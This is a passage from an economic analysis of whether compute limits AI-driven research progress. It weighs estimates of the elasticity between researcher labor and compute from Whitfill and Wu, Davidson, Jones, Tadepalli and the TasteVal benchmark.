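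Oberfield and Raval instead compare plants at a single date, so they need no assumption about how technology changes over time. Comparing plants that face different input prices can show how input use responds to prices, if the price differences are unrelated to other differences between the plants. The resulting elasticity is not purely short-run, because managers in a high-wage area may have had decades to choose equipment that suits local wages.

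Comparisons between countries cover still longer adjustments, and Atkeson and Kehoe's long-run evidence on energy comes from such comparisons. However, countries with expensive energy may also differ in climate, industry and policy. Gechert and his coauthors find that comparisons between countries raise the estimated σ for capital and labor, which is a reason to be wary of high long-run estimates for energy from the same method.

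To isolate equilibrium bias, researchers also need to observe invention. David Popp does this for energy, using records of research spending. Hassler and his coauthors cite his finding that spending on energy research and spending on other research are negatively correlated, at −0.41, as support for their own trade-off between the two technologies. Researchers can see from spending data that effort moved toward saving energy, which they can't infer from a rise in output per unit of fuel alone, but they can't see how much fuel the resulting inventions saved. The most informative design would follow users of an input after a sudden change in its supply and separately record their existing equipment, purchases of older designs, and use of new inventions.

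## What estimates of the labor–compute elasticity measure

Economists who study AI labs have much less data. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ between cognitive labor and research compute based on what labs buy. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of their model give σ values of 2.6 and about zero.

Their method relies on labs responding to prices. Suppose a lab wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, the lab uses more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more:

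ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of human researchers, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no cognitive labor before 2025, so H is all of the cognitive labor. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor, a σ of 2.6 means that compute per researcher rises about 400-fold and spending on compute rises about 40-fold relative to spending on wages. If σ is zero, compute per researcher doesn't change, and spending on compute relative to wages falls to a tenth of its previous level.

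### Where the data come from

Whitfill and Wu had to assemble these quantities from several sources. The headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include all staff, not just researchers. The wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using.

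Research compute is the weakest of the four. Whitfill and Wu estimated it as one third of the total compute each lab used to train its notable models, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, which makes the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three.

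A constant error of this kind would not affect the estimate of σ, because the regression gives each lab its own intercept. But if the true ratio changed as compute got cheaper, the estimate is wrong.

### Two versions of the model

The other version starts from the idea that labs need to test ideas at close to the scale of their largest models. As those models grow, each test takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for, x·K/T, where T is the compute the lab uses for training. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The regression becomes

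ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

Compute got much cheaper over the decade, but near-frontier experiments got more expensive because training runs grew so fast. The same purchases therefore look like substitution toward a cheaper input if the input is measured as raw compute, and like continued use of a more expensive input if it is measured as near-frontier experiments.

The table shows the main estimates and several checks. The standard errors, in parentheses, account for uncertainty in the data, except in the last row.

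| Sample or method | σ, compute as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

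σ cannot be negative in this model, but with a standard error of 0.42, the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is also compatible with the 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval found for manufacturing.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions in their paper. The data for the compute version are somewhat better, but adding training compute to the regression changes the coefficient on prices enormously, which shouldn't happen if that version is right. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham and others, they call the findings inconclusive.

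### Problems with each estimate

Adjusting the price of compute for better algorithms lowers the estimate of σ from well above one to slightly below it, although Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as giving similar results. They assume that better algorithms double what a chip can do every eight months. Useful compute then gets cheaper faster than chips do, so the same growth in compute per researcher looks like a weaker response to price.

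However, the equation behind the adjustment counts better algorithms in the price of compute and leaves them out of its quantity. At σ = 1, for instance, algorithms that make each chip more useful shouldn't change the number of chips a lab wants per researcher, but in the adjusted equation that number rises. Rearranging the earlier formula for relative marginal products gives the correct version, where A_K is the multiplier on compute:

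ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) × ln A_K

If prices, algorithms and compute per researcher all followed steady trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 together imply a corrected σ of about 1.5. Labor and compute would still be gross substitutes in this version, but weaker ones.

A more basic problem with the near-zero estimate is that research compute in the data is always a third of training compute, so every lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, leaving only the relation between prices and headcount. A σ of −0.10 means that, for given training compute, a lab had 0.1% more staff for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. The data don't show how labs trade researchers against experiments,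 which is what σ is supposed to measure.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks, also doubts that near-frontier experiments are the right input. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the field could run fewer and fewer experiments near that scale. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But labs keep many results to themselves, so the number of experiments per lab may matter more than the number across the field. Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle this either, because Whitfill and Wu fix the number per lab by assumption.

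Both versions also assume that labs can buy as much labor and compute as they want at the going price. But a fast-growing lab has trouble hiring and training people quickly, big customers get discounts on chips, and some compute comes through partnerships with cloud companies. Researchers may also have become better at using compute, which would raise both their wages and compute use. Whitfill and Wu tried to address this by using only the wage changes predicted by local pay for skilled workers. This made little difference to the results, but local pay may itself rise when AI companies expand.

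Finally, σ may not be constant, as Whitfill agreed when a reader of an early version raised the point online. He noted that if σ is falling, AI progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down once σ drops below one. The estimate for 2020 onward is lower than the one for the whole period, but the errors are too large to tell whether σ fell.

### Which horizon the numbers describe

Technology does not stay fixed over a decade of AI research. In 2014, DeepMind was training agents to play video games. By 2024, all four labs were building large language models and had become much better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. The estimates therefore mix substitution under fixed methods with changes in the methods, some of which labs may have made because compute was getting cheaper.

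The estimate of 2.58 depends mostly on the long decline in the price of compute, so it's closer to a long-run elasticity. Controlling for training compute removes much of that trend and leaves smaller movements around it. An estimate based on those movements is closer to a short-run elasticity and more easily distorted by errors in the data.

Suppose that cheaper compute induced all of the change in technology, and that the change consisted of multipliers on the two inputs. A regression on good data would then give the long-run σ, and solving the earlier formula for the short-run σ gives

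σ = [(2 + δ)σ_LR − 1]/(σ_LR + δ)

| Long-run σ | Short-run σ, δ = 1 | δ = 0 | δ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | none | none | none |

(A cost curvature δ of −0.5 is the same as state dependence of 0.5.)

A long-run σ of 2.58 is thus consistent with a short-run σ between about 1.4 and 1.9, but no short-run σ in the table gives a long-run σ near zero. Even if labs must use the inputs in fixed proportions in the short run, the long-run σ is 1/(2 + δ), so a value of 0.1 would require a δ of at least 8. If σ is close to zero in the version with near-frontier experiments, it's almost certainly a short-run value.

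But the difference in time horizon can't reconcile the two estimates. With the values of δ in the table, a short-run σ of zero corresponds to a long-run σ of 0.33 to 0.67, still far below 2.58.

Some of the change in technology would have happened regardless of the price of compute, and this can also distort the estimates. The regression with near-frontier experiments omits x, the factor for learning from smaller runs. Suppose the true σ is 0.4, and x happened to rise by 0.8% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Even with perfect data, the regression would estimate σ as 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.08. So a true σ of 0.4 could produce the published estimate if labs got better at extrapolating from smaller runs while compute got cheaper.

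### Could this be strong bias?

If 2.58 is instead a short-run elasticity, it exceeds 2 + δ whenever δ is below 0.58. AI research would then have strong equilibrium bias, and compute would become more valuable relative to labor as labs got more of it.

This is hard to believe. If a lab buys both inputs at market prices and develops its own methods, it would want to specialize in one input if there were strong bias between them. But labs spend a lot on both. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute.

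Strong bias could also come from inventions that spread across the whole field, which no single lab controls. In that case, compute should have become more expensive relative to labor as compute per researcher grew, but it became much cheaper. More likely, the estimate of 2.58 already includes changes in technology or is too high.

### Borrowed values

Many forecasters take σ from estimates for other parts of the economy. The research group Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 0.7 for manufacturing to argue that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, though it acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. In Davidson's reconstruction of the argument, compute limits progress to about six times today's speed, but he wasn't sure where Epoch's limit of less than tenfold came from. A limit on speed doesn't by itself limit how much efficiency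 can eventually improve.

The manufacturing estimate comes from comparing plants in different places, so it already includes much long-run adjustment, though this adjustment may have little in common with redesigning experiments.

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of economic growth, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He finds that knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The value of σ matters little because, at his central values for everything else, AI takes over tasks fast enough for an explosion even if σ is zero. This result doesn't show that the compute ceiling is unimportant, since his σ concerns substitution between research tasks, his model uses compute only to run AI researchers, and his range excludes values above one.

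### Davidson's maximum-speed argument

Davidson inferred ρ from his judgment of how fast AI software could improve if a lab had today's compute and an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. He thinks a maximum below 10 times today's speed is implausible and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. With equal weights on labor and compute, maximums of 10 and 30 times correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1.

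He based the speeds on his own reasoning and on talking to AI researchers about what abundant labor could do. It could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, optimize every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. He also cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that a lab whose researchers were all as good as its best employee would progress six times as fast as one whose researchers were all of median ability. At ρ = −0.4, unlimited labor raises speed only 5.7-fold, so better researchers alone would use up about the whole gain. (The comparison is rough, because a real lab already has some of its best people.)

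This approach uses no data from manufacturing, but it depends on guesses about a situation far outside anyone's experience. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed. The σ implied by a given maximum speed also depends on the weight on compute, which Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending shares to be about two thirds.

| Maximum speed | σ, weight on compute 0.3 | σ, weight 0.5 | σ, weight 0.67 |
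|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 30 times today's | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 100 times today's | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Davidson's estimate is a long-run one, because researchers who imagine unlimited labor also imagine it redesigning the experiments. It may still be too high for a long-run σ. In the earlier example where abundant labor also led the lab to improve its technology in general, the maximum speed was 8 and the long-run σ was 0.6, but inferring σ from that maximum would give 0.75. A high maximum speed still benefits a fast-growing lab, but some of it comes from general improvements in technology rather than easier substitution.

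### Models without a constant σ

All of these numbers assume a CES function. One proposed alternative drops it and multiplies powers of the inputs:

dA/dt = constant × A^(−b) × (A^c·K)^m × (A^d·L)^n

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, while c and d measure how much better algorithms increase effective compute and effective labor. The exponents m and n are the returns to each input. With K and L fixed, progress explodes if cm + dn − b is greater than one.

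This condition does not include σ because the model multiplies powers of labor and compute, which makes it a Cobb-Douglas function with σ fixed at exactly one. The model therefore rules out a compute ceiling by assumption.

Its more useful feature is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs as well as making researchers more productive. We can add this to Whitfill and Wu's growth equation too. If better algorithms raise effective labor and effective compute in the same proportion, constant returns to scale mean that research effort also rises in that proportion. The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1, whatever σ is. Even gross complementarity doesn't prevent an explosion in this case, because neither input falls behind the other. But if experiments have to keep growing along with the largest models, that growth cancels the reduction in compute per experiment.

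A CES function is also symmetric in the two inputs. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, a lab with today's researchers and unlimited compute could likewise never exceed 5.7 times its present speed. Modeling the view that more compute always helps, while more labor stops helping at, say, ten times today's speed, requires a function like Y = K^m·g(L), where g levels off at ten.

In such a model, the apparent σ depends on which input changes. Relative marginal products change as if σ were one when compute grows and labor doesn't, but as if σ were below one when labor grows and g starts to level off. Whitfill and Wu's data come from a decade in which compute per researcher grew enormously, so they might be a poor guide to what happens when labor becomes the abundant input.

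### Asking researchers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to get better estimates is to ask research managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Under a CES function, labor and compute are gross complements if the product of the first two answers is smaller than the third, and gross substitutes if it's larger. The test works for any weight on compute, even if some parallel research is wasted.

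Doubling the inputs reveals very little about the elasticity. The table shows the product of the gains from increasing each input separately, assuming equal weights and constant returns to scale. Under constant returns, increasing both inputs together by a factor of 2, 10 or 100 increases output by exactly that factor.

| Increase in each input | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
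| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 15 | 100 | 915 |

No manager can guess the effect of a doubling precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2. The possibilities are much easier to tell apart for a tenfold increase, but managers have less experience with changes that large.

The questions also need to specify a time horizon. In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers thought of a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone with the usual compute and abundant AI workers 30 times as fast as people. An estimate is short-run if the researcher imagines carrying out the original plan faster, and closer to long-run if they imagine a completely different plan, so interviewers could ask for both.

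### Trials that would separate the horizons

Randomized trials would be more convincing than guesses. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labor as well, and suggest substituting cheaper AI labor for human labor. Using AI would make it practical to increase labor tenfold or a hundredfold.

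To measure the short-run σ, a lab could randomly divide its teams into four groups: one with the usual labor and compute, one with ten times the labor, one with a tenth of the compute, and one with both changes. Each team would keep its existing procedures for a few weeks. Cutting compute is cheaper than increasing it, and provides the same information about σ if σ is roughly constant over the range.

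To measure the long-run σ, the same teams would keep their allocations for perhaps a year and could change their methods however they liked. They would have to believe that their allocations would last, because a team that expects its chips back next month has little reason to learn to work without them.

At the end, the lab could test the old and new methods with the same amounts of labor and compute to see whether the new ones are biased toward labor. Comparing the new methods with those the unchanged group developed over the same year would show how much of the bias came from the shortage of compute. The lab could use records of where each method came from to distinguish new inventions from existing techniques.

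Such a trial would understate the difference between teams, because they talk to each other and methods that one team invents would spread to the others. A year in one lab also can't show what a whole field would invent over several years. And an improvement that works in small training runs may fail in large ones. Ho and Whitfill want separate scaling experiments to check this, but only a few companies have enough compute to run them.

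A lack of time could also be mistaken for a lack of compute. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a sudden increase in labor may achieve little in a month even if chips are plentiful. Ho and Whitfill describe a model by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much a surge of research can achieve at once. A trial could test for this by giving some teams more labor and more compute together. If those teams also barely speed up, compute wasn't what held them back.

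As AI does more of the research, labs' own accounts may become more informative about σ, because how a lab divides its chips between AI researchers and experiments is some evidence of its value. If AI researchers become twice as efficient and nothing else changes, the lab should move chips toward them if σ is above one and toward experiments if σ is below one.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The agents also became able to do work that only people could do before, so this growth isn't good evidence of a high σ. To estimate σ from such figures, economists would need to know how much of the growth came from agents getting cheaper at tasks they could already do.

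## Conditions under which AI research would become less bound by compute

Existing data don't show how σ would change once a lab had adapted to abundant cognitive labor, so forecasters have to reason about it. In Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson took an idea from Charles Jones, whose model of production methods has a long-run elasticity of one, and applied it to a lab that suddenly gets millions of AI researchers.

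Davidson expects research to speed up only a little at first, because the lab's methods would still need a lot of compute. The AI researchers would then reorganize the work around abundant thinking, and the compute ceiling would disappear. This change might take people years or decades, but it might take fast-thinking AIs only days or weeks. An observer might hardly notice the early period and would just see a ρ close to 0, which means a σ close to 1.

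The argument works only if σ is higher in the long run than in the short run, AI research can be reorganized around labor, the change is quick, and it raises σ to about one. Davidson relies little on this argument. It is second in his list of seven reasons to doubt a severe compute bottleneck, which he orders roughly from least to most important. He concludes from it only that values of ρ very close to 0 deserve as much weight as economists' estimates.

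### Where the value of one comes from

The theory supports the claim that σ rises as technology adjusts, as long as growth in the lab's size doesn't itself favor compute. It gives much less support to the claim that σ equals one in the long run.

Davidson's source is Jones (2003), *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*. Jones wanted to explain how American income per person could grow at a steady rate for 125 years while equipment kept getting cheaper. In standard growth theory, this requires a production function that is Cobb-Douglas in the long run. He therefore assumed one, which he admitted was "somewhat arbitrary", and then justified it by proposing that ideas follow a Pareto distribution.

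Jones inferred a long-run σ of one from the growth of a whole economy, but AI research is more like a single industry. In his data for 1960 to 1996, capital's share of income had a significant trend of at least 0.1 percentage points a year in 22 of 35 American industries. In agriculture it rose from about 25% to over 40%. If the long-run σ were one and the weights were fixed, the shares would have returned to their old levels. Other things may have caused the trends, but the trends give no reason to expect a σ of one in every industry. Jones also cites the economist Pol Antràs, who warns that estimates near one typically come from studies that ignore technological change, which biases the estimates toward one.

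Even within Jones's model, research speed still has a ceiling if the number of ideas is fixed. In his later version, each idea uses labor and capital in fixed proportions. Suppose compute takes the place of capital, and the chance that an idea multiplies compute by more than x is x^(−κ). The best of N ideas then has a multiplier of about N^(1/κ), and no amount of labor can raise a lab's speed beyond what that idea allows. If κ is 2 for both inputs and the lab knows 10,000 ideas, its speed rises with the square root of labor until labor has grown about a hundredfold, then levels off at about ten times where it started. Raising this ceiling tenfold takes a hundred times as many ideas.

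A σ close to one can also give very different predictions from a σ of one. Davidson writes that the predictions for his range of ρ, −0.2 to 0, differ little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The CES formula with equal weights gives larger differences. With a thousand times the labor, research is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2, and with 100,000 times the labor it is 16 times as fast.

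### Better researchers need less compute

The best direct evidence that thinking can save compute comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn define this as skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results once the problem is chosen. The benchmark's eight tasks include selecting training data, pre-training language models, and making models resist adversarial prompts.

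The person or AI system under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out on a single H100 chip. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

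Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, which much of AI research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who had seen the scoring method. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The benchmark also counts consecutive hours on one chip. A researcher who is twice as efficient on this measure gets the same result in half the time, but might not get it in the same time with half as many chips.

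### Why a saving in compute is not an elasticity

TasteVal shows that better cognitive labor can replace some compute. To infer σ from the reduction in compute, we would also need to know how much more effective labor Opus 5.5 supplied than the experts did. The table uses the CES function with equal weights to show the factor by which a lab can cut compute and keep its present speed as labor grows.

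| Labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 3.2 | 10 | needs none |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | no limit | needs none |

A 2.3-fold saving in compute could come from 2.3 times the effective labor at σ = 1, or from 3.5 times as much at σ = 0.71. At σ = 0.5 no amount of labor would save that much, but the confidence interval includes savings below twofold, which would be possible at that σ. The weights on labor and compute are also uncertain, since an expert's 40 hours of chip use made up only about $100 of the $9,123 cost, whereas a large lab spends more on research compute than on salaries.

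More skilled researchers might make compute more productive rather than count as extra labor. Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as a multiplier on compute, which corresponds to A_K in the CES function. If taste works this way at every amount of labor, making taste 2.3 times as good raises the compute ceiling by the same factor and leaves σ unchanged.

One of their experiments comes closer to trading labor for compute, because it varies the amount of thinking but not the model. They ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of effort. In a fourth setting, they made it keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. Efficiency rose across the four settings. Compared with the highest ordinary effort, the forced thinking made compute go 1.38 times as far and raised total cost by 53%.

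This is a rate of exchange between thinking and compute. To estimate σ, we would need to know how quickly the rate worsens as the model thinks more. We can't determine that from these data, because the confidence interval for the 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18. The model also had only 40 hours of chip use to adapt its methods, which is much too short to measure a long-run elasticity.

### Methods that stretch compute, and whether they run out

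Opus 5.0 also worked differently when it had to think for longer. It often predicted an experiment's numerical result in advance, set criteria for stopping the experiment, and searched the literature more widely. To avoid wasting compute, the best human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. There are therefore several ways to save compute by thinking more, and the models do not yet use all of them.

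How far σ can rise depends on the menu exponent ω, which measures how much labor productivity the lab must give up for each gain in compute productivity. We don't know ω for AI research, but we can ask whether compute-saving ideas are running out.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were. Most adjusted a standard recipe or combined published methods, and some changed a published method. None contained an invented component, nor did any of the experts' submissions or any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. So far, tuning and combining known methods has been enough for large savings. If those methods run out and invention is harder, further savings will take more research.

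Some compute savings have a definite limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. A saving is also less valuable if it applies to only part of the work. If a lab spends half its experimental compute on training test models and half on evaluating them, cutting the compute used for training a hundredfold reduces the total by only about half. To save much more, the lab needs evaluation methods that use less compute.

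State dependence would also raise the long-run σ if past compute-saving work mainly helps researchers find more ways to save compute. Records of experiments might help in this way, because a lab can use them to choose later experiments. But *Research is exploration*, an essay on how researchers learn, describes research taste as a stock that comes from experience with experiments and depreciates as the frontier moves. If so, a lab that ran fewer experiments would gradually lose some of the judgment that let it cut back. Nobody has measured s for compute-saving research.

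An AI lab chooses its methods and inputs together, which rules out strong absolute bias within the lab. Strong relative bias is also unlikely. If it held, a lab dividing a fixed stock of chips between running experiments and running AI researchers would put them all to one use, but labs use chips for both. Labor and compute can still be gross substitutes (σ > 1), because that doesn't require strong bias.

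### Experiments that thinking could replace

Cognitive labor could also take over tasks that now need compute. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict results by giving them descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the scores of earlier experiments from the same run, then asking for the next score.

Forecast errors were measured relative to how much scores had typically changed between experiments earlier in the run. Predicting that each score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

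Closing half the gap doesn't let a lab skip half its experiments, because researchers learn most from the experiments whose results they can't predict, and they would still need to run those. The predictions also drew on at least two scored experiments from the same run, so part of the information behind them already came from compute. Still, accurate predictions would let a lab concentrate its compute on the questions that researchers can't answer by reasoning alone.

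Davidson describes an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate any computational experiment by doing a neural network's calculations in their heads. In principle, then, cognitive labor can replace compute in every task. Davidson accepts that nobody could do this in practice. It would be especially pointless for AI researchers that themselves run on chips, since running the experiment directly would take far less computing power.

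If some experiments remain necessary, their share of the work matters more than how well researchers can do the rest by thinking. As in the earlier task example, σ can be above one while labor takes over tasks from compute, and fall below one once the only tasks left for compute are those labor cannot do.

### Easier substitution and general progress

Davidson gives a separate reason for optimism, which is that compute can become less of a constraint even if σ stays the same. If AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. He suggests either raising ρ or counting experiments instead of compute as the input. Counting experiments describes the change more accurately, because the lab can run more of them whether or not labor has become abundant.

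The table compares a general doubling of experiments per chip with adjustment along a fixed menu of methods (ω = 1). Both start from σ = 0.71 and equal weights, and both double the compute ceiling.

| Change | σ | Speed with today's labor | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Methods adjust to labor | 0.78 | 1 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
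| Experiments per chip double | 0.71 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 11.3 |

General progress speeds up research even with today's labor, while adjustment along the menu helps only once labor has grown. If a lab gets more from its chips as its AI workforce grows, an observer could easily mistake general progress for adjustment along the menu and overestimate the long-run σ. To tell them apart, we would have to ask whether the lab would have made the same improvements without the additional labor.

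Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion shows how much more general progress can matter than σ. It separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. As AI technology A improves, efficiency grows as A^η and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). An explosion occurs if and only if

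λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ allows for duplicated effort, and σ is the elasticity between research tasks. If efficiency grows too slowly, a fixed stock of chips can't supply enough AI labor. If capability grows too slowly, the human-only tasks hold everything else back.

At Tadepalli's central estimates, doubling cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain progress. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulated draws. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

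σ appears only in the capability condition, which always holds as σ approaches one if capability improves at all. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, and both conditions hold in 49%. So if reorganization raised σ to one in every draw, the share with an explosion would rise by only seven percentage points.

Tadepalli's model has no experimental compute, but we could adapt his capability condition by letting μ measure how fast AI progress shrinks the share of tasks that need experiments. To meet the adapted condition with a fixed stock of research compute, the ceiling would have to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Nobody has estimated this μ. The model also treats an AI with better taste than any human as more efficient at the same task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

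Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how taste could add to the feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' model, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since December 2025, efficiency with experimental compute has doubled for every 4.6 points on this scale, or risen about 16% per point. If AI directed all experiments and research spending no longer went to people, this effect would make algorithmic progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better AI researchers. If people still received a third of research spending, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation from small tasks.

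### Findings that appear only at frontier scale

More experiments per chip may not help if the important findings appear only in very large training runs. Davidson considers the objection that labs need near-frontier experiments, which might each use 1% of a lab's compute. Better algorithms wouldn't let a lab run more of these experiments, because each would still take the same share of its chips. Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ rests on the same reasoning.

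Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller shares of a lab's compute. He also replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer without slowing algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures consistent with this scarcity. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the field can run falls by roughly a fifth to a third each year.

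But the number of researchers grew at the same time, so fewer experiments need not have meant slower progress. Suppose that σ is 0.71, that labor and near-frontier experiments have equal weights today, and that a year ago the field had half the researchers and 1.4 times the experiments. Under these assumptions, research was only 80% as fast a year ago as it is now. Labor could therefore have been the main constraint in the past even if experiments are becoming the main one. The history is stronger evidence against a σ of zero, at which extra labor can't make up for a shortage of experiments.

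Evidence also suggests that small experiments miss a lot. As Tadepalli reports, Hans Gundlach and his coauthors retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6. A researcher who judged ideas by their benefits in small runs would have greatly undervalued some of the best ones.

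Extrapolation might still work if researchers measured how an idea's benefit grows across experiments at several small scales. It might also get easier if the stock of chips stopped growing. For the past decade, researchers have had to use small experiments to predict results at a scale that grew several-fold each year. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest runs would stop growing in raw computing power, and researchers could keep learning how small runs relate to large runs of that size. Each very different algorithm would still need some large tests.

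In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list experiments among several possible bottlenecks. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How fast a lab could adjust

Labs can quickly change who does the work. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, although it adds "given enough compute" when describing where this could lead. Labs can change some methods just as easily. Opus 5.0 began to predict results and set stopping criteria as soon as it had to think longer, and a lab could adopt practices like these within days.

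New methods take longer because a lab has to test them, and the tests use compute, the scarce input. Suppose a lab spends half its research compute on testing new ways to do experiments. In one week, those tests can use only about 1% of the lab's annual research compute. If they need 10%, the change takes about ten weeks, however fast the AI researchers think.

Finding enough new ideas to keep raising the ceiling could take much longer. Suppose that every idea takes the same amount of compute to test, and that compute for testing has grown 3.3-fold a year, like the stock of chips. All past testing would then equal about ten months of testing at today's rate. On fixed hardware, doubling the number of tested ideas would take about ten more months, and reaching a hundred times the current number would take over 80 years. In the example based on Jones's model, that hundredfold increase would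 raise the ceiling tenfold.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Jones assumes that researchers draw ideas without aiming at any particular kind. AI researchers in a lab short of compute could look specifically for compute-saving ideas and reject many bad ones by thinking. If they needed only a tenth as much compute per idea, doubling the number would take one month. Davidson's "days or weeks" requires either larger savings or many methods that labs already know but don't yet use.

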